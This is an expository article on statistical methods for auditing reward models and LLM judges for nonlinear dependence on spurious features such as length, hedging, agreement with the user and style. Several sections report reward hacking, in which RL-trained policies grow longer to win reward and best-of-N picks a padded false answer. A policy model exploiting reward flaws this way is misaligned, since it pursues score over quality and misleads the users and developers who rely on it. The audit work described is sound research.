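# Detecting nonlinear dependence of learned rewards on spurious features

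## Reward models, judges and features that should not matter

A reward model is trained on preference data to give a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers use these scores to train chatbots and to pick the best of several candidate answers, so the scores ought to track quality. They often also track other features, such as the number of words, and the usual check for this is the correlation between score and feature. Correlation can miss a nonlinear dependence. Suppose a reward model scores a batch of answers, a third of them 100 words long, a third 300 and a third 500. The short answers average 1 point, the medium ones 2 and the long ones 1. The correlation between score and length is zero, but the average score still changes by a point with length, and training on these scores would push a chatbot towards 300 words regardless of the question.

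The numbers are invented, but real reward models show nonlinear patterns of this kind. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fitted a flexible curve to the scores of reward models they had trained. Reward rose almost linearly with length for short responses, flattened for longer ones and in some cases fell slightly for the longest. An auditor with a table of scores and feature values can look for such patterns using regression, kernel methods (which compare responses pair by pair) and estimates of how much information the feature carries about the score. These tools can show whether the average score varies nonlinearly with the feature, whether the spread of scores changes with it, and whether either pattern remains among responses of equal quality.

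### From preference pairs to a score

Training starts with pairs. A person, or sometimes another model, sees a prompt $x$ with two responses and marks one as better: call the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. Developers then take an existing language model and add a final layer that turns its internal representation of the text into a single number, $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things from paired comparisons, links the scores to the choice:

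$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance for either response. A lead of 1 point means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

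A pair adds 0.13 to the sum behind this average if the model ranks it correctly by 2 points, and 2.13 if the model ranks it incorrectly by the same margin.

The formula uses only the differences in score between responses to the same prompt. If every response to one prompt gained 5 points, the loss would not change, so preference data determine the reward only up to an added constant that can differ between prompts (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Bias Substitution*). Scores on different prompts are therefore not strictly comparable, which complicates any audit that pools them.

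The loss also has no term for quality, so using any feature that helps predict the recorded choices lowers it. Length helps a little. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that the preferred response was the longer one in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs in three preference datasets. A reward model can rely on length far more than the data warrant. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reported that an ordinary reward model agreed with the human choice in 86.8% of test pairs where people had chosen the longer response, but in only 39.3% where they had chosen the shorter one, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

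### Judges

A judge is a language model prompted in plain language to grade a response or choose between two. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) includes a prompt for rating a response from 1 to 10 after comparing it with a reference answer. *CAMEL* (2026) includes one for choosing A or B, with instructions to disregard length and order. A reward model returns a number on a continuous scale, but a judge usually returns only a coarse grade or a choice, which gives an auditor less information per response.

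Evaluators average such choices to score a whole chatbot. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a version of GPT-4 compares the chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The chatbot's win rate is the average probability that GPT-4 prefers its answer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested how much wordiness alone could change the win rate in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They changed only the style instruction given to the baseline model, whose win rate against its own standard answers is 50% by definition. Its win rate fell to 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

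Newer judges still have this problem. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that read both images and text, and found them more vulnerable to padding an answer than to reordering the answers. The size of the effect differs between model families, according to *Judging the Judges* (2026), so a correction developed for one company's judge may not suit another's.

### Why a small flaw in the score matters

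Best-of-N, the simplest way to use a score, samples N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, used N = 8.

Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the language model itself, which is then called the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

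Both procedures select for high scores, and so for anything the reward model overrates. Even a tiny error can decide the outcome. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, give an example with two answers to why leaves change colour in autumn. One is short, plain and correct, while the other is long, uses bold phrases and invents an "autumn hormone". A reward model called FsfairX scored the correct answer at −3.0468 and the false one at −3.0312. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap is only a 50.4% preference for the false answer, but best-of-N with these two candidates always returns it because only the order of the scores matters.

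Reinforcement learning compounds such errors over thousands of updates. Singhal and colleagues trained a policy with PPO on long-form question answering, and its average response grew from 100 tokens (word pieces) to 230. When they compared responses of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. Responses can also grow in newer systems and with rewards that don't come from a Bradley-Terry model. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the score comes from a checklist of criteria, responses grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778 during training.

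### Turning features into numbers

A spurious feature is a measurable property of a response that should not affect its score once quality is fixed. An audit needs one number per response for each feature, and a count is enough for surface features. Length is the number of characters, words or tokens. Shinoda and colleagues also count paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that produce bold type, and they measure overlap with the prompt as the share of the response's tokens that also appear in the prompt. An audit can measure list use by counting the lines that begin with a bullet or a numeral.

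Other features take some staging. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, audited five reward models this way:

- For expressed confidence, they wrote each answer twice, once plainly and once after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", which gives a feature with values 0 and 1. In a second test they attached a label of low, medium or high confidence. The hedge cut the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average when it stood before the correct answer.
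- For agreement with the user, they put a suggested answer into the user's message and recorded whether the response that scored higher endorsed it. They kept only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion. Even so, the models sided with a wrong suggestion in roughly 24% to 63% of cases.
- Position is the place of the correct option in a list, A to D. (For a judge that compares two responses, it is simply first or second.) Results shifted by between 2% and 28% across positions.

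Resemblance to a particular model's style is the least obvious to measure. Fein and colleagues took ten language models and computed how probable each of them finds a given response. For a model $m$ that assigns the response $y$ probability $P_m(y \mid x)$, the style measure is

$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = \frac{\log P_m(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)} - \underset{p \neq m}{\text{median}}\ \frac{\log P_p(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}$$

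Dividing by the text's length in bytes keeps responses from looking improbable just because they are long, and subtracting the median of the other nine models adjusts for how probable the text is for models in general. A positive value means that the response looks more like $m$'s writing than the other models' writing. The average correlation with reward was weak, about 0.1 in magnitude, but each reward model had positive or negative correlations of magnitude 0.2 to 0.4 with some individual models.

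### Correlation, independence and tests

The Pearson correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how well a straight line relates two quantities. For feature values $f_i$ and scores $r_i$ with averages $\bar f$ and $\bar r$,

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)(r_i - \bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2}}$$

In the opening example, the short answers are below average in both length and score, so they add positive products to the numerator. The long answers are above average in length but below average in score, so they add negative products that cancel the positive ones. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks. It equals 1 whenever the score rises with every increase in length, however unevenly, but it can also be zero when the score rises and then falls by the same amount.

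Independence is a much stronger condition, which requires the score to have the same distribution at every value of the feature. A statistical test takes independence as its null hypothesis, the assumption being tested. It computes a statistic from the data, then the probability of getting a value at least as extreme if the null hypothesis is true. If that probability is below a threshold, usually 5%, the test rejects the null hypothesis. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a false positive, and with a 5% threshold this happens in about one in twenty audits of a reward model whose score is independent of the feature.

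Power is the probability that the test rejects independence when there is some dependence. It depends on the number of responses and the shape of the dependence. A test based on the Pearson correlation has good power to detect a reward that rises steadily with length, but very little power to detect a balanced preference for medium length, however many responses the auditor collects.

### How the length correlation became the standard figure

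In June 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* gave the name "verbosity bias" to a judge's preference for longer responses that are no clearer or more accurate. The same month, Wang, Ivison and colleagues reported in *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) that, across models trained on different datasets, a model's win rate with GPT-4 as judge had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in its responses.

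Two papers from October 2023 examined reward models in the same way, using individual responses. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng et al., 2023) plotted reward against the logarithm of length for 4,000 outputs. Singhal and colleagues drew eight responses to each prompt, computed the correlation between reward and length within each set of eight, and averaged the results. The averages were 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 on their three datasets. Computing the correlation within each prompt also avoids the arbitrary shifts in reward between prompts.

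Within months, Chen and colleagues reported Pearson and rank correlations with length alongside the accuracy of their reward models, and added a term to the training loss to push the Pearson correlation towards zero. The Pearson correlation ended at −0.03 and the Spearman correlation at 0.006. Audits in 2026 still report such correlations. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which debiases a reward model by reweighting its training pairs, uses a correlation of −0.228 between those weights and the difference in word count to gauge how much the method merely corrects for length.

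### When length is a sign of real detail

An answer may be long because it contains more, and Singhal and colleagues grant that rewarding length can be legitimate for this reason. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested concise, default and detailed answers from two current models. Scores rose with length in both, since a longer answer has more chances to mention items on the checklist. Some of those mentions are surely useful to a doctor. In the rubric-based training runs, criteria that require something to be present were correlated with length, while those that require something to be absent hardly were. The longer responses also made more claims, each of which could be wrong.

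A correlation between response length and flattery score cannot show whether judges reward length or whether longer responses really flatter more, since praise takes words. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit in which judges scored Google's Gemini models for flattery, reports a Spearman correlation of 0.178 between the two and leaves this question open. In one category of prompts the correlation was −0.163 because the most flattering responses were short and gushing, a pattern that a judge merely counting words would not produce.

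Dependence on length is therefore not always an error. Fein and colleagues require only that length make no difference when correctness is fixed. A model's scores can rise with length across a benchmark but fall with length when correctness is fixed. On RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, the scores of a leading reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B, had a Spearman correlation of 0.267 with length, which suggests a mild preference for long answers. On school maths problems, where each correct solution came in a concise and a wordy version, Fein and colleagues found that the newer reward models tended to score the wordy version lower. The correlation on RewardBench 2 may arise because its longer responses are better on average, or because of differences between its prompts. The maths problems separate length from correctness because their answers can be checked, but most requests to chatbots have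 no answer key.

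## Why zero correlation does not show independence

Leave quality aside for now and take the simpler question of whether length and score are related at all. Pick a response at random from the audit's table, and write $L$ for its length and $r$ for its score. "Unrelated" could then mean any of three things:

- Zero correlation means that the straight line that best fits the scores is flat. In symbols, the covariance $\mathbb{E}[Lr]-\mathbb{E}[L]\,\mathbb{E}[r]$ is zero.
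- Mean independence means that the average score is the same at every length, or $\mathbb{E}[r\mid L]=\mathbb{E}[r]$.
- Independence, as before, concerns the whole distribution of scores, including its spread and its extremes.

Each condition is stricter than the one above it. If the whole distribution stays the same then so does its average, so independence implies mean independence. Mean independence in turn implies zero correlation. To see why, average the product $Lr$ among responses of equal length, where $L$ is a constant, and then average the results across lengths:

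$$\mathbb{E}[Lr]=\mathbb{E}\big[L\;\mathbb{E}[r\mid L]\big]=\mathbb{E}[L]\,\mathbb{E}[r].$$

The last step uses mean independence, and it makes the covariance zero. Neither implication works in reverse, as two toy reward models show.

### A hump and a change in spread

Example A is the opening example of 100, 300 and 500 words with the randomness removed. Length $L$, measured from the middle in units of 200 words, is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The reward $r$ is 1 at the middle length and 0 otherwise. The product $Lr$ is always 0 and the average of $L$ is 0, so the covariance is 0, even though length completely determines the reward.

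Correlation can also be zero when the curve is not a symmetric hump. *On Measures of Dependence* (Rényi, 1959) gives the example $r=5L^3-3L$, with $L$ distributed uniformly between −1 and 1. As length $L$ increases, the reward $r$ rises, falls and rises again, but their covariance is $5\cdot\tfrac15-3\cdot\tfrac13=0$.

In example B, short answers score −1 or +1 and long ones score −2 or +2, all with equal chance. The average is 0 for both lengths, so mean independence holds and the correlation is zero. But the absolute value of the score determines whether the answer is short or long. This dependence is heteroscedastic, meaning that the spread of the score changes with length. It affects best-of-N selection because only long answers can get the highest score, +2.

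Example A needs a feature with at least three values. If a feature has only two, such as whether an answer is hedged, the best-fitting line passes through the average reward at each value, so it is flat only when the two averages are equal. Zero correlation then implies mean independence, and the remaining concern is the kind of dependence in example B.

Audits of judges often check only the average score. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) calls a judge unbiased if a rewrite that preserves an answer's content, such as one that adds a plausible academic citation, leaves the expected score unchanged. It describes this kind of definition as standard in research on judges. Under this definition, a judge would count as unbiased even if the rewrite made its scores vary twice as much, as long as the average stayed the same.

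Mean independence also depends on which quantity the auditor averages. In example A, the average length is 0 both for responses that score 1 and for those that score 0, so an auditor who averaged lengths at each score, instead of scores at each length, would miss the dependence. In example B, averaging scores at each length would miss it, but averaging lengths at each score would reveal it, because the average length changes with the score.

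### The best curve in the feature

The square of the Pearson correlation is the share of the reward's variance that the best linear fit on length $L$ explains. The auditor can extend this measure by replacing length with any function of it, $h(L)$, such as its logarithm, its square, or an indicator for answers of 200 to 400 words, and finding the highest correlation with the reward that any such function can reach.

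Write $m(L)=\mathbb{E}[r\mid L]$ for the average score at each length. By the same two-stage averaging as before, the covariance of $h(L)$ with $r$ equals its covariance with $m(L)$, since the scatter of scores around their average at each length cancels out. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

$$|\rho(h(L),r)|=\frac{|\mathrm{Cov}(h(L),m(L))|}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(h(L))\,\mathrm{Var}(r)}}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(m(L))}{\mathrm{Var}(r)}}=\eta .$$

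The inequality becomes an equality when $h=m$, so the best transformation of length is the curve of average scores itself. Rényi proves the result this way. Here the correlation ratio means $\eta^2$, the share of the score's variance that the best curve explains, although Rényi uses the name for $\eta$. The correlation ratio is 0 exactly when the average score is flat and 1 exactly when length determines the score, as in Example A.

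Zhao and colleagues carry out this search with a neural network. They encode the length of a response as 32 numbers, pass these through a small network, and train the network to maximise the Pearson correlation between its output and the reward. The search isn't restricted to straight lines, because the network can learn nonlinear functions of length. Every eight steps, they switch between training this network and training the reward model to reduce the correlation. If the network always found the best curve and the penalty reached zero, the average reward would be the same at every length. That would remove the hump in example A but leave example B unchanged, because no function of length correlates with the reward there.

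The formula for $\eta$ describes the underlying distribution, but an auditor has to estimate it from a finite table. If no two responses have the same length, some curve passes through every point, and the estimated correlation ratio is 1 even if the rewards are pure noise. The auditor therefore has to either limit how sharply the curve can bend or group similar lengths together. Zhao and colleagues, for example, plot average rewards in bins 25 tokens wide because the averages at single lengths varied too much.

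### Transforming the reward as well

Domanovitz and Erez (2019), in *On the Importance of Asymmetry and Monotonicity Constraints in Maximal Correlation Analysis*, object that the correlation ratio "equals zero too easily". Example B is a case in point. The remedy is to transform the reward too. The maximal correlation, which Hans Gebelein introduced in 1941, is the highest Pearson correlation that any pair of functions can achieve:

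$$S=\sup_{h,\,g}\;\rho\big(h(L),\,g(r)\big).$$

Here "sup" is the supremum, the smallest number that none of the correlations exceeds. By the argument above, the best $h$ for any fixed $g$ is the curve of averages of $g(r)$, so $S^2$ is the largest correlation ratio that any transformed reward can have. *Calibrating dependence between random elements* (Kagan and Székely, 2019) starts from this form and derives the other. In example B, $g(r)=|r|$ turns the scores into 1 for short answers and 2 for long ones, so the maximal correlation is 1.

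The maximal correlation between length and score is zero only if they are independent. Rényi shows this with step functions. Let $h(L)$ be 1 for lengths below some cut-off $a$ and 0 otherwise, and let $g(r)$ be 1 for scores below $b$ and 0 otherwise. If the maximal correlation is zero, these functions are uncorrelated for every $a$ and $b$, so the chance that a response falls below both cut-offs is always the product of the two separate chances, which is the definition of independence. Distance correlation and mutual information are also zero only under independence, and both are also positive in examples A and B.

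Each extension enlarges the set of allowed transformations, so the measures always come in the same order:

$$|\rho|\;\le\;\eta\;\le\;S\;\le\;1 .$$

Computing the correlation ratio in both directions, score on length and length on score, would be enough for examples A and B, but it can't always replace the harder search. Rényi gives a case where even the larger of the two ratios fails to detect dependence, using a point placed at random in a disc. The average height is zero at any horizontal position, and the average horizontal position is zero at any height, so both ratios are zero. The coordinates are still dependent because a point near the left or right edge can't be high or low. Their maximal correlation is 1/3, and squaring both coordinates is enough to reach it. The equivalent in an audit would be a reward model that gives middling scores to very short and very long answers but scores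 medium-length answers anywhere from terrible to excellent.

Share prices show the pattern in example B, in that a large move in either direction tends to follow another large move. In *Statistical dependence*, Tjøstheim, Otneim and Støve (2018) simulate such a series and find a correlation of only 0.018 between successive values, although the model makes them strongly dependent. An established check is to correlate the squares of successive values instead. A sensible first check in an audit is the equivalent, correlating length with the squared distance of each score from the average. In example B, that correlation is 1.

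Tjøstheim and colleagues note that the maximal correlation, which requires a search over every function, is generally difficult to compute. The usual method, alternating conditional expectations, starts with a guess for $g$. It sets $h(L)$ to the average of $g(r)$ at each length, then sets $g(r)$ to the average of that $h(L)$ at each score, and repeats these two steps, rescaling as it goes.

A high maximal correlation may also mean little. Domanovitz and Erez construct two numbers that share only their last binary digit. Suppose lengths and scores are whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, random except that even lengths always come with even scores and odd lengths with odd scores. The maximal correlation is 1, since $h$ and $g$ can each equal 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones. But the average score is 511 at even lengths and 512 at odd ones, a difference too small to matter to a developer. The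 maximal correlation therefore "equals one too easily" to measure how much length affects the score.

Domanovitz and Erez propose a compromise that allows any function of the predictor, here length, but only increasing functions of the reward, with a slope between some constant $\kappa$ and $1/\kappa$. Setting $\kappa=1$ gives back $\eta$. Any value strictly between 0 and 1 gives a measure that is zero only under independence and one only when length determines the reward. Halving only the negative scores in Example B is enough to make the averages differ, with long answers at 0.5 and short ones at 0.25. There is no known simple way to compute this measure exactly, and Domanovitz and Erez approximate it.

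Even a measure that is zero only under independence does not guarantee a test that finds every dependence. *Minimax optimality of permutation tests* (Kim, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2020) cites a proof by Berrett and colleagues that no valid test of independence is uniformly powerful against all alternatives. However many responses an auditor collects, there are substantial dependences that a given test will probably miss, so the auditor has to decide which shapes of dependence to look for.

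### What remains after subtracting a line

A common way to correct for length is to subtract a constant times the length from the reward. Example C shows what this does to a reward that rises and then levels off. Lengths 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equally common and have rewards 1, 2, 2 and 2. The average length is 2.5 and the average reward 1.75, so the least-squares slope is

$$\frac{\sum (L-2.5)(r-1.75)}{\sum (L-2.5)^2}=\frac{1.5}{5}=0.3 .$$

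The fitted line is $1+0.3L$. Subtracting it leaves the following:

| Length | Reward | Fitted line | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.2 | −0.2 |

The correlation with length fell from 0.77 to exactly 0, but this isn't evidence of success because least squares always leaves a remainder uncorrelated with length. The correlation ratio of the remainder is still 1.

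The correction also creates a preference among the three longer lengths (2, 3 and 4), which originally tied at 2 points. Length 2 now leads length 4 by 0.6 points, which is a 65% preference under the Bradley-Terry formula. A developer who selected responses with the corrected score would get length 2 every time.

Real reward models have curves of roughly this shape. In the fit by Zhao and colleagues, the curve bent at about 100 tokens. A single slope fitted to such a curve is too shallow for short responses and too steep for long ones.

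The same caution applies to reward models trained with a penalty on the Pearson correlation. *CoLD* (2025) describes such a penalty for models that score each step of a mathematical solution. It states that a small correlation between the score and the step's length indicates reduced reliance on length. This is true of linear reliance. But the penalty targets this correlation directly, so a low final value mainly shows that the training worked as intended. A curve like the remainder in example C would incur no penalty.

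### Why ranks do not help

Many audits report the Spearman correlation alongside the Pearson correlation, and some add Kendall's tau. Kendall's tau is the number of response pairs in which the longer response scores higher, minus the number in which it scores lower, divided by the total number of pairs. Rank measures are less sensitive to outliers than the Pearson correlation. When Tjøstheim and colleagues added three outliers to 500 simulated points, the Pearson correlation moved from −0.53 to −0.36, while the Spearman correlation moved only from −0.52 to −0.49.

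Rank correlations can still miss dependence. Replacing values with their ranks changes the spacing between them but keeps their order, so a hump-shaped relationship remains hump-shaped. In example A, the lengths have ranks 1, 2 and 3, and the rewards have ranks 1.5, 3 and 1.5, since the two zeros tie. The short and long answers again contribute opposite products, so the Spearman correlation is 0. In example B, the four possible scores −2, −1, 1 and 2 have ranks 1 to 4. Long answers have ranks 1 and 4, and short answers have ranks 2 and 3. Both average 2.5, so the Spearman correlation is again 0. Kendall's tau is also 0 in both examples.

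| Example | Pearson | Spearman | Correlation ratio | Maximal correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: hump | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B: change in spread | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C: remainder after subtracting the line | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

Example C is a partial exception. Its remainder has a Spearman correlation of 0.2 with length, so a large audit using rank correlation would detect the remaining dependence but not its shape.

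Correlation can also be near zero when a quadratic relationship is noisy. Tjøstheim and colleagues simulated 500 points in which one variable was the square of the other plus random error. The Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations were −0.001, −0.03 and −0.02, none significantly different from zero.

After training, the reward model in *ODIN* had a Kendall's tau of 0.008 with length, compared with 0.422 for the ordinary reward model. Its Pearson and Spearman correlations with length were also near zero. The paper concludes that the rank correlations are "also eliminated", even though the training penalised only the Pearson correlation. Together, the three figures are good evidence against a steady rise or fall in reward with length on that test set. They are weak evidence against a hump, where reward rises and then falls, and no evidence against a change in the spread of rewards as length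 increases.

There is some reason to suspect that a reward trained with ODIN's method can peak at medium length. When Zhao and colleagues trained such a reward model and used it for best-of-N, it chose fewer very long responses, but the choices moved mainly towards medium-length responses rather than short ones. A peak in the reward would have this effect, but so would a set of candidates in which the medium-length responses happened to be best. The lengths of the chosen responses don't show which explanation is right.

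The style audit by Fein and colleagues also uses Spearman correlations, computed for each reward model over 4,800 responses, two for each of 2,400 prompts. The average correlation is weak, at about 0.1, which rules out a strong and steady preference for the typical model's style. But a reward model that scored moderate resemblance to that style above both extremes could produce the same figure.

### The Gaussian exception

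There is one well-known case in which zero correlation does establish independence. Rescale length and score to have mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that they are jointly Gaussian, meaning that their joint density is

$$p(L,r)=\frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{L^2-2\rho Lr+r^2}{2(1-\rho^2)}\right).$$

When $\rho=0$, the middle term disappears and the density factors into a function of $L$ and a function of $r$, so $L$ and $r$ are independent. For any $\rho$, the average score at each length is the straight line $\rho L$, and the variance around it is $1-\rho^2$ everywhere. The relationship has no curve or change in spread, and $\eta$ and the maximal correlation both equal $|\rho|$.

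Zero correlation implies independence when $r$ and $L$ are jointly Gaussian, which is a stronger condition than each being Gaussian on its own. Suppose $L$ is Gaussian with mean zero and a fair coin flip decides whether $r$ is $L$ or $-L$. Both variables are Gaussian and their correlation is zero, but their absolute values are always equal, so they are dependent. Taking logarithms of the lengths, or transforming both variables to have Gaussian distributions, therefore isn't enough to make the exception apply. The central limit theorem doesn't help either, because it concerns averages over many responses and an audit examines individual ones.

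Two variables can be dependent even when their scatter plot looks like a round Gaussian cloud. Tjøstheim and colleagues give the example of the bivariate t distribution, which resembles the Gaussian but has more extreme values. Its two variables are never independent, even when they are uncorrelated, because an extreme value of one makes extreme values of the other more likely. If the score and $L$ follow this distribution with five degrees of freedom and no correlation, the variance of the score is 1.25 at $L=0$ and 3.5 at $L=3$.

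The assumption of joint Gaussianity is false for many features because the values are discrete. Hedging takes two values, the position of an option takes four, and judges often give whole-number grades. For length, the assumption is circular because it implies that the mean reward is linear in length and that the spread around it is constant, which the audit is meant to check. The fit by Zhao and colleagues bends at 100 tokens, which is enough to rule out joint Gaussianity for those reward models.

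### Opposite effects that cancel

A reward model can also treat length differently on different prompts. Suppose half the prompts are factual questions, where short answers score +1 and long ones −1, and the other half are requests for essays, where the scores are reversed. Short and long answers are equally common in each half. The correlation between length and score is −1 for the questions and +1 for the essays.

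If we pool the prompts, half of the short answers score +1 and half score −1, and the same is true of the long ones. Length and score are therefore independent in the pooled table, so the Pearson correlation, the correlation ratio and the maximal correlation are all zero. No other statistic computed from length and score alone would reveal the dependence within each type of prompt, so the auditor needs a third column that records the type. Best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, so it would return a short answer to every question and a long one to every essay request. Users might even want this, but a developer couldn't detect it from the pooled statistics.

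With more than two lengths, the cancellation affects the spread of the scores. Let $L$ be −1, 0 or 1, with $r=-L$ for the questions and $r=L$ for the essays. The average score is 0 at every length, but the scores are all 0 at medium length and ±1 at both extremes. The spread changes with length, as in example B, so an auditor who finds it growing towards the extremes should check whether two groups of prompts have opposite slopes.

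In Simpson's paradox, a relation vanishes or reverses when data are pooled or split. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) reports a case from language models. It tested whether training a model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. The analysis that ignored context showed no such effect, but the one that accounted for context showed that bias had become significantly worse in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

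The evidence is good that the slope for length differs between prompts, but weaker that it changes sign. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that a response one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 60% of the time, rising to 66% for prompts one standard deviation higher on one of the paper's prompt scores. The longer response is more likely to win in both cases, so pooling these prompts would average the effects without cancelling them. *The Granularity Gap* does report a change of sign in its audit of Gemini models, where flattery scores rose with length overall but fell with length in one category of prompts.

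Averaging scores from several judges can also cancel opposite correlations. *CoEval* (2026) ranks language models with a panel of four judges. As judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to give longer responses lower scores (correlation −0.177), while SmolLM2 tended to give them higher scores (0.234). The average of all four judges' scores had a correlation of 0.010 with length (95% confidence interval −0.039 to 0.057). *CoEval* describes this average as statistically indistinguishable from length-neutral.

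Unlike pooling prompts, averaging judges produces the score that CoEval uses, so if one judge's error offsets another's on every response, those errors don't affect the score. But a correlation near zero doesn't show that the errors cancel on every response. Suppose one judge gives responses of lengths 1 to 4 scores of 1, 2, 2 and 2, as in example C, and another takes off 0.3 points for each unit of length. The correlation of their average with length is exactly zero, but the average still peaks at length 2.

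## Setting up the audit and plotting the mean and the spread

An audit starts from a table with one row per response, giving its prompt, feature value and score. Before plotting or testing anything, the auditor has to choose a scale for the feature and decide whether to work with single responses or pairs, and whether to mix responses to different prompts. These choices matter because a dependence that is obvious under one choice can disappear under another.

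### Tokens or log tokens

Suppose a reward model adds one point each time the length doubles, so that answers of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tokens score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The score has a correlation of 1 with the logarithm of length, but 0.93 with length itself, and the plot against length is curved. Whether a relationship counts as nonlinear therefore depends on the scale. Log tokens are usually the better default for length, because most collections contain many short responses and a few very long ones, and on the token scale those few can determine the slope of a fitted line.

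Taking logarithms can straighten a curve that only rises, but like taking ranks, it can't remove a hump. The flattening curve that Zhao and colleagues found might look fairly straight when plotted against log tokens, but the slight fall at the longest lengths in some of their models would still be there.

Averages in bins that hold equal numbers of responses are the same on either scale, and so is the correlation ratio. Straight-line fits and the variance tests described below depend on the scale, so an auditor should state which one they use. Many responses have no bullets or exclamation marks, and zero has no logarithm. Giving zero counts their own bin solves this.

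### Single responses or pairs

Plotting the difference in score between two responses against their difference in length suits paired preference data and removes any constant that the reward model adds to every answer to a prompt, but it can also hide the reward's dependence on length. In example A, the reward is 1 at medium length and 0 at the short and long lengths. Going from short to medium gains a point and going from medium to long loses one, so the average difference in score for a one-step increase in length is zero. It is also zero for a two-step increase, from short to long, so the plot is flat even though length completely determines the reward.

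The remedy is to keep both lengths and fit a curve $m$ to the pairs through

$$r_1-r_2=m(L_1)-m(L_2)+\text{error},$$

which recovers the hump.

A judge that only chooses between two answers doesn't score either one separately, so some auditors have only differences to work with. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) converts GPT-4's preference probabilities in AlpacaEval into score differences by inverting the logistic function, then regresses them on the differences in length. Such a regression can miss a preference for medium length, though this is less likely if the baseline model's answers are all about the same length.

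### Pooled prompts or one prompt at a time

Here are two prompts with two answers each:

| Prompt | Length in words | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 100 | 2 |
| Question | 300 | 0 |
| Essay request | 300 | 4 |
| Essay request | 500 | 2 |

In the pooled table, the average reward is 2 at every length, so both the correlation and the correlation ratio are zero. But for each prompt, the shorter answer scores 2 points higher, and best-of-N would return it every time. Unlike the cancellation between opposite preferences, this one occurs even though the reward model prefers short answers to both prompts. Pooling hides that preference because the essay request has longer answers and higher rewards on average.

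The covariance splits into two parts. Writing $x$ for the prompt,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(L,r)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(L,r\mid x)\big]}_{\text{within prompts}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[L\mid x],\,\mathbb{E}[r\mid x]\big)}_{\text{between prompts}} .$$

With length in hundreds of words, the within-prompt part of the example is −1 and the between-prompt part is +1.

Centring means subtracting from each reward the average reward for its prompt. This removes the between-prompt part, and the four rewards become 1, −1, 1 and −1. A centred audit tests whether the longer of two answers to the same prompt tends to score higher, rather than whether longer responses tend to score higher across the whole collection, as a pooled audit does.

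The right question depends on how the developer uses the scores. Best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model does the same in effect, because adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt leaves the best policy unchanged, as Lamparth and colleagues note. Centred rewards are therefore the relevant ones for both.

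Centring does affect the choice of training data from a large pool, because responses to different prompts then compete. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) took 378 prompts with four human-rated responses each and kept the 30% of responses that a reward model scored highest. They then repeated the selection after centring each score by subtracting the model's average score on separate reference answers to the same prompt. The ranking within each prompt stayed the same, but 23% to 50% of the selected responses changed. For all six reward models in their main analysis, the average human rating of the selected set fell, by 0.07 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 4. The prompt averages that centring removes therefore held information about quality, at least in this dataset, where differences between prompts accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings.

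Audits that report a pooled correlation next to a within-prompt figure can be hard to interpret. *PIKA* (2025) scored five candidate responses to each of 5,000 prompts and reports a pooled correlation of 0.31 between length and reward. The longest candidate won for only 30.8% of prompts, which the paper presents as evidence that length is not the dominant factor, but this is about one and a half times the 20% expected if length made no difference. Neither figure shows the shape of the relationship within prompts.

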